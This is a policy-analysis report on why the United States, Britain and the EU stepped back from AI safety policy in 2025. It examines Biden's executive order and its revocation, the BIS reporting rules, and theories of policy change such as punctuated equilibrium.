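# Theories of policy change and the 2025 retreat from AI safety policy

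## The AI safety policies of 2023 and 2024 and their reversal in 2025

AI safety policy is the set of rules, agreements and public institutions through which governments try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, a think-tank review of American and European policy, covers harms ranging from hiring software that penalises résumés containing the word "women" to pathogens that someone might one day engineer with AI. Governments wrote most of this policy in 2023 and 2024, when the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and several allies set up testing institutes, held summits and, in a few places, put legal duties on developers. During 2025 the US government reversed most of what it had done, and the British government and the EU moved the same way on some points. In this report, "the retreat"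 means that reversal.

### What governments built

The policies came soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. Within four months, 58 percent of American adults had heard of it, and a widely noticed letter had called for a pause in training more capable systems (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). By late May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive had testified to Congress and warned of human extinction.

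The Biden administration first asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that made public commitments welcoming third-party oversight (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Citing Ben Buchanan, a former White House special adviser for AI, Kraus reports that the G7 countries' 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, also voluntary, was "built heavily upon" these commitments.

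On 30 October 2023 Biden went further and signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in the Federal Register, contains the full text, most of which assigns tasks to officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing advanced models. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools that could detect whether a model helped with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The order's eight principles covered workers' rights, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy as well as safety.

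Companies felt the order mainly through section 4.2. It drew on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The section gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The companies had to describe:

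- their training activity, planned or under way, and how they protected it from theft and tampering;
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and power. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting requirements covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences, and any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

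Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) describes this as a duty to share safety results before public release. The order's text was looser. It called for reports "on an ongoing basis", and section 4.2 did not allow officials to stop a release because of poor test results.

Governments set up new public bodies to test AI models. In early 2023 the British government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The United States launched an AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in the Commerce Department in November 2023. Both were to study frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The American institute relied on agreements with developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed up to joint research and testing in August 2024. That autumn the US government announced an international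 network of such institutes, with members including Australia, France and the EU.

Leaders also met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. At these summits, the United States and more than two dozen other countries set out unenforceable principles for AI. The EU instead passed the AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk and sets obligations for each category.

### How much of it was binding

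The US Congress had passed no law giving regulators broad authority over AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence bills.

Federal duties on companies therefore depended on the order and on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, carried it out. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order and two days before his deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. An ongoing duty needed a regulation, which BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It would have required companies to notify the bureau every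 quarter of large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. BIS never finished it. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by the privacy association IAPP, reported that work on the rule stopped on 20 January 2025, along with the requirement to submit test results.

The notice also gives the best official estimate of how many companies the duty covered. BIS put the number above the thresholds at between zero and 15, and said that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each company if 15 reported. The company count and the remark about the threshold deserve some caution because they come from the passage in which the department had to certify that small businesses would not suffer, and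 there it had good reason to stress how narrow the rule was. BIS also expected the number of companies to grow. Even so, the rule cannot have burdened many firms when almost no existing model crossed the threshold.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants much stricter regulation, also calls the vast majority of efforts under the safety label voluntary and industry-led. It points out that companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic helped set the standards the safety institutes used. "Vast majority" is an advocate's description, not a count, but it agrees with what BIS reported.

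States and the EU legislated more than the US federal government did. Colorado enacted a consumer-protection statute for AI in May 2024, but California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them before release. The EU had by far the most law that could be rolled back, because its AI Act already set dates for obligations to take effect.

### The reversals of 2025

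The table below lists the main steps in date order and sorts them by what changed. "Words" means a change in what officials said or agreed to, with no legal effect on developers. "Organisation" means a change in a public body's name, mission or instructions. "Binding duty" means that a legal obligation ended or did not come into force. The classifications are judgements, and a few steps could be classified differently.

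Several of the dates come from official documents. In the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump confirmed that he had revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January. Executive Order 14179, which replaced Biden's order, is in the Federal Register (2025). Two accounts by policy analysts, DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) and Fuelle and Lang's *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (2025), cover the February summit in Paris. A client note from the law firm Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), gives the date of the change to chip exports.

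| Date in 2025 | Step | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Binding duty | Reuters |
| 23 January | Trump orders a review of all action taken under 14110, and a new AI action plan | Organisation | Federal Register |
| 11 February | The US and UK decline to sign the Paris summit's statement | Words | DFRLab |
| By 12 February | The European Commission drops its proposed AI Liability Directive | Binding duty, proposed only | AI Now Institute |
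| February | The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | Organisation | Fuelle and Lang |
| March | NIST tells partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expects of members | Words | German Marshall Fund |
| March | Virginia's governor vetoes a bill on high-risk AI | Binding duty, proposed only | Fuelle and Lang |
| 13 May | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Binding duty, not yet in force | Reed Smith |
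| June | The Commerce Department renames US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Organisation | German Marshall Fund |
| June | G7 leaders issue a statement on AI that omits the word "safety" | Words | Kraus |
| June | Texas enacts an AI law after removing its provisions on high-risk systems | Binding duty, proposed only | Fuelle and Lang |
| July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Words | Kraus |
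| December | Trump sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Organisation | German Marshall Fund |

Of these thirteen steps, only the first ended a legal duty already in force, which applied to at most fifteen companies. Four others stopped duties that had not yet begun. The Diffusion Rule is the least typical of these four because it concerned the worldwide export of AI chips more than the safety of models. The Biden administration had issued it on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, and companies had until 15 May to comply. BIS withdrew its support two days before that deadline and, in separate announcements at the same time, tightened other controls on advanced chips.

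The renamed institutes are the hardest to classify. Kraus allows that the British change might be largely branding. But UK AISI also said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, after pledging in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, and CAISI took on the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This report classes these as changes in organisation because they affect what staff do.

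The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the fullest statement of the new policy. Trump had called for it in January, in the same order that began the review of Biden's measures. The plan included a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and said that AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. It also said that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome rules. However, the plan kept testing, and parts of it resemble Biden's policies. It directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, asked agencies to deal with high-risk uses of AI, and recommended that NIST write guidelines on deepfakes.

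### The change of tone before the election

Officials had started to talk differently before the November 2024 election. On 24 October, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke at the National Defense University about a new security memorandum on AI that Executive Order 14110 had commissioned. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he said the American lead was "not guaranteed" and that a rival with weaker models could still win by deploying them faster. He asked for more chips, more foreign talent, and tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power. He also defended testing the most advanced systems before release, and argued that safety standards would speed adoption, much as they had once let trains run faster. The AI Now Institute reads the speech as casting the government as an enabler of the leading AI companies, which is fair to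 its emphasis but understates how much of it still concerned safeguards. The shift had come earlier in Europe. Kraus notes that France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, only eighteen months after the French government had proposed extending the act to cover them.

### What an explanation has to fit

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day of his inauguration, at a rally in a Washington arena, fulfilling a campaign promise (Frazier, 2025, *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*). The order had lasted just under fifteen months. Other steps went at the ordinary pace of government. The Commerce Department took until June to rename its institute, and the action plan took six months.

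The American election does not by itself explain why policy also shifted in other countries. The British institute changed its name under a Labour government that had taken office the previous summer. Emmanuel Macron told the Paris summit that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act, and NATO planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, accepting some procedural risk to do so. An explanation based only on American politics has to treat these developments as imitation, the result of pressure, or coincidence.

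The retreat was also uneven. Governments renamed the testing institutes but kept them, and the United States stayed in the international network, which now calls itself a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science. Two budget-office memos of 2025 require federal agencies to apply risk management and human oversight to "high-impact" AI, in language that partly mirrors Biden's. An industry lobbyist told IAPP that work already completed under the revoked order would probably stay in place unless agencies chose to replace it. States also kept legislating. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and set up channels for whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a near-identical law, and legislators of both parties have introduced similar bills in seven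 other states. Section 4.2 of the revoked order had companies report privately to one federal bureau, whereas California's law requires more public disclosure and fines violations. A frontier developer may therefore have more legal duties in the United States after the retreat than before it.

Twelve of the thirteen steps fall between 20 January and the end of July 2025, which suggests that the change of president was a cause. But the French reversal and Sullivan's speech came before it, so an explanation has to account for these early signs as well as the cluster.

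Four established theories of policy change in political science could apply here. Punctuated equilibrium theory holds that policy changes little for long periods and then shifts abruptly when people come to see an issue differently or a different institution takes charge of it. The advocacy coalition framework describes policy as a long contest between alliances that share basic beliefs, in which an outside event such as an election can give one side the advantage. Theories of structural power hold that governments favour business because they depend on its investment, even when no company lobbies. Ideational theories trace change to the ideas that define what a problem is and what policy is for. No published study appears to have tested all four against the retreat, so applying them to it relies largely on inference. A simpler explanation that needs none of these theories is that a new president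 took office and withdrew orders his predecessor had issued without Congress.

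## The simplest explanation, a new president and revocable orders

The simplest explanation of the retreat is that American AI safety policy rested on an executive order, which lasts only as long as the sitting president wants it, and that the Republicans promised to repeal this one and Trump did. Each of these claims is largely true. If together they fully explain what happened in Washington in 2025, there is no need for a theory of attention, coalitions, business power or ideas.

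The federal duties on developers came from Biden's order, not a statute, so a president could withdraw them without a vote or public consultation. Critics on the right objected to making policy this way from the start. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, "The White House should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree."

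Trump began signalling that he would scrap the order soon after Biden signed it in October 2023, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican platform included a pledge to do so. Delegates adopted the platform on 15 July 2024, a week after a party committee approved it (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). In the platform, the party called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The party supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

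Trump kept the promise within hours of taking office, although AI was a small part of what he signed. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 Biden orders and memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg), between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the preamble, Trump justified the revocations by citing diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and the burden of regulation, but did not mention AI. In a December order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he instead credited the revocation to Executive Order 14179, his separate AI order of 23 January. He also described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

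### What happened to each part of the order

Executive Order 14179 mattered because revoking Biden's order did not cancel everything agencies had done under it. In the new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump set a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". He told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review every action taken under the old order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant any available exemptions in the meantime.

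Trump set no end date for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders can follow it only through particular changes. *The Road Ahead for U.S. Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (Box, 2025), a background paper for the think tank ORF America, was still urging the administration that spring to identify the policies it would withdraw. The paper reported one early change at NIST, which had removed work on content authentication (ways of showing where an image or text came from) from its agreement with the AI Safety Institute's outside partners.

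The table sets out the fate of the main parts, and of some related policies that people often assume fell with the order.

| Policy | After 20 January 2025 | Legal form it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on training, security and red-team tests | Ended at once; BIS stopped work on the permanent rule | None |
| Rules for agencies' own use and purchase of AI | Trump gave the budget office 60 days to revise them; the new versions keep risk management for "high-impact" uses | Budget-office memos |
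| US AISI | Continued with a narrower mission, and became CAISI in June | A Commerce Department body with voluntary company agreements |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Continued; the action plan recommended deletions | A voluntary guide that Congress ordered in early 2021 |
| One-off reports, guidelines and hiring drives | Finished work stood unless the review reopened it | Varied |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Outside the revocation; Trump ordered a review of all Biden's security memoranda | A separate presidential memorandum |
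| National emergency over cyberattacks | Continued | An executive order of 2015 that Biden's order had amended |

Agencies had already done substantial one-off work. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2024), published a week before the election, claimed that they had completed every action due by then, more than 100 in all. The administration had reason to judge its own work generously so close to the election, and many of the actions were reports or plans. Still, revoking an instruction does little once officials have followed it. The security memorandum survived the first day because it had been signed separately and had its own legal standing, although Biden's order had required officials to write it, as the think tank CSIS notes in *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

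The company reports had neither protection. They were due on an ongoing basis, no regulation yet backed them, and they stopped the day the order was revoked.

### How long executive orders usually last

Studies of how long executive orders last show that revocation is much less automatic than the baseline implies. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a method that estimates how the risk of an event changes with circumstances over time. Thrower found support for a theory that revocation depends on both the circumstances at signing, such as which party controlled Congress, and current ones, such as who is president. Orders written during conflict between the president and Congress lasted longer, which Thrower attributes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* to better drafting and wider agreement.

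Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected this dataset, extended it to early 2021 and reran the models. They found 65 orders assigned to the wrong revoking president and 20 missing revocations. A single 1986 Reagan order revoked more than 360 mostly obsolete orders, about 23 percent of all revocations in the original data. After the corrections, the main estimates could be positive, negative or statistically insignificant, depending on which control variables the model included. The finding that held up best was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

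Even so, presidents have not revoked most orders. Lowande and Poznansky count roughly 1,600 revocations among some 6,500 orders. The manuscript *Between Two Fires*, which covers a shorter period, reports that presidents later revoked 31 percent of the orders issued from 1949 to 2013 and amended another 21 percent. It also reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of a predecessor's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine in his, and Trump revoked 11 in 2017.

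Lowande and Poznansky's data end before Biden's AI order, but their published coefficients allow a rough estimate of its chances. Their preferred model is a logistic regression, which gives the probability that a president revokes an order during the next presidential term. Biden signed his order under divided government, his successor came from the other party, and that party then controlled both houses of Congress. Most of the order consisted of instructions to agencies, which fits their category of orders whose effects a successor can easily reverse. In the version of the model without control variables, the sum for such an order is:

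−2.395 + 0.518 + 1.455 − 0.979 = −1.401

This is the logarithm of the odds, which converts to a probability of about 20 percent. For a successor from the same party, with Congress still under one party, the same method gives 13 percent. If Biden's order had moved land, money or staff in ways that are hard to undo, its chance of revocation under Trump would have been about 10 percent. These figures are crude. Some of the coefficients behind the 10 percent figure have very wide margins of error, and controlling for inflation and the passage of time would probably raise all three estimates. Still, an analyst relying on the historical record in 2024 would have expected the order to survive, but Trump revoked it.

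The model erred because it leaves out two facts. The first is the explicit promise to revoke the order, which was unusual because few executive orders get their own sentence in an opposing party's platform. The second is the scale of what Trump did in 2025. Thrower (2025) recounts in *Trump’s executive orders can make change* that he had promised about 100 executive orders on returning to office, many of them aimed at Biden's legacy. On his first day he revoked 67 of the 162 executive orders Biden had signed, far more than Bush, Obama or he in his first term had revoked in a full first year.

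*Between Two Fires* finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face a hostile Congress or strong public disapproval. Both constraints were also weak in this case. Republicans held both chambers of Congress. Box cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 59 percent of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of chatbots than too much, but Fortune observed during the campaign that AI was not yet a top concern for voters.

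### Where the explanation runs short

The baseline explanation fits the dates very well. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and the slower steps partly followed deadlines he had set. Executive Order 14179 gave officials 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan, and the White House published it that month.

This explanation accounts less well for the content of the new policy. The fact that a president can revoke an order doesn't determine what he will replace it with, or which parts he will want to restore. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025), written in March, argued that officials were targeting the order's diversity provisions and had few objections to engineering safety. It predicted that Trump would restore some of the order and end up with a framework much like Biden's. It noted that Elon Musk, then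 a senior adviser, had backed a six-month pause on training powerful models and California's SB 1047.

If that reading is right, the safety duties fell because they shared a document with provisions on equity. *Between Two Fires* offers a reason why a president might accept this loss: rewriting a long order takes far more negotiation between agencies than revoking it. Fewer than 1 percent of the amendments made between 1949 and 2013 rewrote an order on a large scale. But this argument covers only the first day. The review under Executive Order 14179 gave officials a chance to bring back whatever they valued. They kept risk management for the government's own use of AI, but did not bring back the company reports in 2025. Trump was also selective about Biden's work on AI. Biden's order of 14 January 2025, meant to speed up the building of AI infrastructure, was not on the first-day list, although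 an order signed two days later was. Trump revoked the infrastructure order only on 23 July, according to the legislative notes reproduced by CounselStack, six months after he revoked the order meant to make developers report.

A better version of the baseline would include Trump's existing views. Box describes an order from his first term, signed in February 2019, that aimed to "sustain and enhance" American leadership in AI. The 2025 order uses the same verbs but replaces "leadership" with "dominance". In 2020 his budget office had warned agencies against a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI systems to an impossibly high standard. Much of the replacement policy therefore looks like a return to 2019 and 2020. Including these views improves the fit, but the explanation then depends on Trump's preferences without explaining where they came from or why so many others came to share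 them.

The testing body, US AISI, is even harder for the baseline to explain. It had no statute behind it. The Stimson Center notes that bills to give it one were before Congress, but without them the Commerce Department could have closed the institute more easily than BIS could have repealed a finished regulation. It survived anyway. A defender of the baseline can reply that Trump kept it because he wanted to, which is probably true, but the same could be said of any outcome. Box suggests a more informative reason, which is that the institute was testing what chemical and biological models could do, a national security concern, and gave Washington a voice in international debates about AI safety. Lowande and Poznansky's coding rules are also consistent with its survival, since they treat a new agency that spends money and does new work as hard to reverse and an advisory task force as easy.

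The baseline explains little outside the federal government. Of the thirteen steps in the previous section's table, Trump or his appointees could take eight on their own authority, though Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris statement. The G7 statement needed other governments' consent. The remaining four were decisions in London, Brussels, Virginia and Texas, and no American executive order bound any of them. American pressure may have influenced European decisions after January 2025. Vice President JD Vance used the Paris summit to attack excessive regulation, and the Stimson Center mentions Trump's threat of tariffs on the EU if it kept targeting American companies. But that pressure cannot explain why France turned against rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, or why California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 about five weeks before the election.

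### If a Democrat had won

Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president and the Democratic candidate, would almost certainly have kept the order. Tech Policy Press' *What the Democratic and Republican Parties Say About Tech Policy* (2024) reports that her party's platform listed it among the administration's achievements. The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) quotes a passage praising Biden for having NIST set standards for "extensive testing of powerful AI models" before release. The platform is weaker evidence of what Harris would have done next, because the party finished it in July, before Biden withdrew from the race, and technology was not one of its main priorities.

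If the order had stayed in place, the company reports would have continued, and BIS would probably have finished the rule it proposed in September 2024. There would have been no Executive Order 14179, and very likely no instruction to drop "AI safety" from NIST's agreements and no federal task force to challenge state AI laws. The fate of the chip-export rule is less certain. Biden issued it in his last week and asked for public comments, so even a friendly successor might have changed it.

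Some of the change would have come anyway. Harris told the Democratic convention that "America, not China" would win the competition for the 21st century, in a line GZERO Media quotes, and Sullivan's speech that October pressed for faster deployment. A Harris administration would probably have talked more about competition and security and less about harm, but kept the reporting duties. The British institute's new name, the Virginia veto and the cuts to the Texas bill did not obviously depend on who was president. The European Commission's withdrawal of its liability directive is harder to judge because it came in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris.

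A Democratic victory would not have given the policy a firmer legal basis. In December 2024 a House task force on AI recommended relying on existing laws and sector regulators and, according to the Stimson Center, implicitly ruled out a comprehensive statute. Without one, a Republican president taking office in January 2029 could have revoked the order, as Trump did in 2025.

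## Punctuated equilibrium and sudden shifts of attention

American AI policy changed direction twice in fifteen months, first when Biden issued his executive order on AI and again when Trump revoked it. The change of president explains the second shift, since a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, but it does not explain the first, or why governments suddenly take up an issue they had left alone for years.

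The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory in the early 1990s to explain changes of this kind. They took the name from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) reviews the theory and more than a decade of research based on it, none of it about AI.

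### How the theory works

The theory starts from the limits of attention. It draws on the work of Herbert Simon, who argued that a person can consciously attend to only one thing at a time. Governments do somewhat better because they divide the work. Most issues belong to a policy subsystem, the officials, groups and experts who regularly deal with that issue, and thousands of subsystems can work at the same time out of public view. The president and Congress as a whole can take up only a few prominent issues at once. Within a subsystem, policy changes in small steps as interests bargain. Large changes tend to come when an issue leaves its subsystem and reaches the president or the floor of Congress.

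Baumgartner and Jones define a "policy monopoly" as a subsystem dominated by a single interest. A monopoly has an institution in charge and a policy image that justifies the arrangement. The policy image is the public's shared understanding of an issue, including both facts and tone. The monopoly absorbs pressure for change, which they call negative feedback. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents associated nuclear power with danger and environmental damage.

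A new image draws in people who had stayed away from the issue, and some of them control a venue, an institution with authority to decide it. The American system has many venues, so a campaign that fails in Congress may succeed in a state legislature or a court. Political scientists call the search for a friendlier venue "venue shopping". It can backfire, as in an example Baumgartner and colleagues cite from Virginie Guiraudon's research on European immigration policy. Immigrant-rights groups won cases in national courts, but their opponents then appealed to the EU and weakened those victories.

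Once an issue has moved beyond its subsystem, one change can make the next more likely, a process called positive feedback. The review's main example is crime. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all peaked together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and his co-authors don't name any one of the three trends as the cause because each reinforced the others. After 1968 the trends diverged and the issue returned to its subsystem. According to the theory, institutions founded in such a burst usually outlast it and keep the new policy in place.

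Policy can also reverse without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a policy promotes economic growth but does some harm to human rights. Officials may care about both but attend mostly to growth until a scandal, or a change in who makes the decision, draws attention to human rights. Similarly, someone who has always valued both AI safety and American leadership might support reporting duties when public debate is about extinction and scrap them when it is about China. Elections can shift attention too, so the theory is compatible with the baseline, but it adds a claim about how an election changes policy.

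### Incrementalism and policy windows

Baumgartner and Jones set out to correct incrementalism, the older view that policymakers with limited time and knowledge start from what they did last year and adjust it slightly. Its best evidence came from budgets. In 1966 Otto Davis, M. A. H. Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky found that simple rules based on the previous year's figure described most decisions on the budgets of federal bureaus. They also found temporary and permanent departures from these rules, which they left out of the model. Baumgartner and Jones accept that incrementalism describes most years well, but object that it does not explain the years when policy changes most.

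John Kingdon's account of policy windows, first published in 1984, is more closely related. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies it to American AI policy. Kingdon describes three partly independent streams of activity: problems that people have come to think government should solve; solutions, which specialists refine until they seem workable and acceptable; and politics, which consists of the public mood, interest group activity and the make-up of the government. A window opens when conditions allow an advocate with a solution, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, to join the three streams.

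Baumgartner and Jones use Kingdon's phrase to describe the crime law of 1968, so the two accounts are largely compatible. Kingdon explains how a particular proposal gets its chance, while punctuated equilibrium addresses why the same institutions produce long stability and occasional upheaval. It also predicts the pattern of change across many issues, which Kingdon's account does not.

Kingdon's account fits January 2025 in two of its three streams. In the politics stream, a new administration had taken office. In the policy stream, the Republican platform had proposed six months earlier to repeal Biden's order. The problem stream is harder to find, because no accident or statistic had shown the order doing harm, and its reporting requirement affected few companies.

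### Friction and the shape of change

Baumgartner and Jones began with case histories. Their later work relies more on large data sets and on the idea of friction, meaning the obstacles an institution must overcome before it can act, such as votes, vetoes and procedure. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, argue that friction leads to long periods of stasis interrupted by dramatic changes, rather than to constant gridlock.

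*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig et al., 2009) compares this process to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while pressure builds between them. When the plates slip, the movement reflects all the accumulated pressure, and no extra push is needed that day.

An example with invented numbers shows what this implies for the White House and Congress. Suppose that in each period both receive the same signal of pressure to regulate AI, measured in points. Each adds the signal to any pressure it has not yet acted on. When the total reaches an institution's threshold, in either direction, the institution changes policy by the whole total and starts again from zero. The threshold is 10 points for the White House and 60 for Congress.

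| Period | Signal | Pressure on White House | White House changes policy by | Pressure on Congress | Congress changes policy by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 38 | 0 |
| 7 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 63 | 63 |
| 8 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | 0 |

In period 4, the White House and Congress receive the same signal, but only the White House changes policy. Congress acts only once, in period 7, but its change is more than twice as large as any the White House makes. When the pressure turns against regulation in period 8, the White House immediately reverses part of its policy, while Congress keeps its law.

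In practice, the threshold an issue must cross to get attention moves. Baumgartner and his co-authors point out that an issue gets attention more easily when officials are already dealing with a related one, and less easily during a war or an economic crisis. A party in power may also ignore a problem because the people it affects vote for another party.

Thresholds should produce a recognisable pattern in data covering many issues and years. Governments face thousands of mostly unrelated social conditions, some improving and others getting worse. Under the central limit theorem, the combined changes should roughly follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If governments responded in proportion, policy changes would follow the same curve. Friction instead suppresses small responses and exaggerates large ones, so the distribution of policy changes has a tall, narrow peak near zero, few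 moderate changes and "fat tails", meaning many more extreme changes than in a bell curve.

Kurtosis measures how far a distribution has this shape. The usual version, K, takes each value's distance from the mean, raises it to the fourth power, averages the results and divides by the square of the variance:

K = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ variance²

A normal distribution has a K of 3. In the invented example, K is 2.3 for the White House's eight values and 6.1 for Congress's, though eight values are far too few for a reliable estimate. The fourth power also gives a single extreme value enormous weight. Researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, a related measure that outliers distort much less. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.123.

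Baumgartner and his co-authors calculated both measures for 32 kinds of government and political activity in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. For most kinds, they sorted each year's activity by topic and measured how much each topic's share changed from the year before. The table gives some of their L-kurtosis results.

| Activity | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| National elections | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
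| Bills | 0.21 (House), 0.23 (Senate) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Congressional hearings | 0.33 (House), 0.27 (Senate) | no equivalent | no equivalent |
| Executive orders | 0.25 | not measured | 0.32 |
| Laws | 0.25 | not measured | 0.29 |
| Budgets | 0.48 (budget authority), 0.54 (total spending) | 0.49 (appropriations), 0.43 (spending) | 0.64 |

All 32 series were more peaked and fatter-tailed than a normal distribution, and budgets were the most extreme in all three countries. Other researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern in budgets. *A general empirical law of public budgets* extends it to many Western democracies, parliamentary and presidential, and to different levels of government. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014), a conference paper, tested the fat-tail results and found them highly robust.

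The evidence that friction causes the pattern is weaker. Baumgartner and colleagues predicted that kurtosis would rise step by step, from political inputs such as elections and news, through bills, hearings and laws, to budgets. They conclude that it does, and the American averages for K rise from about 12 to 29 to 61. But with L-kurtosis, which they consider more accurate, the American inputs and the middle group both average 0.26, and only budgets are higher, at 0.51. American executive orders and laws have the same L-kurtosis, although an order needs only one signature and a law normally needs the approval of two chambers and a president. The prediction fits the Danish and Belgian data better.

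These figures describe whole political systems and can't show whether a particular reversal was a punctuation. They also measure how often presidents or legislators turn to a topic, so an order that regulates AI and an order that deregulates it would count the same. In the 2006 review, the theory's founders write that nobody can foresee the timing or outcome of a particular punctuation, and that at almost any time some policy is probably changing abruptly. A single case like the retreat can fit the theory well or badly but can't refute it.

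### Who leads attention to AI

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, offers the most direct evidence on attention to AI. He collected 4.9 million public posts on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He then used keyword lists to identify those about innovation, ethics or international competition. A post could fall into more than one category.

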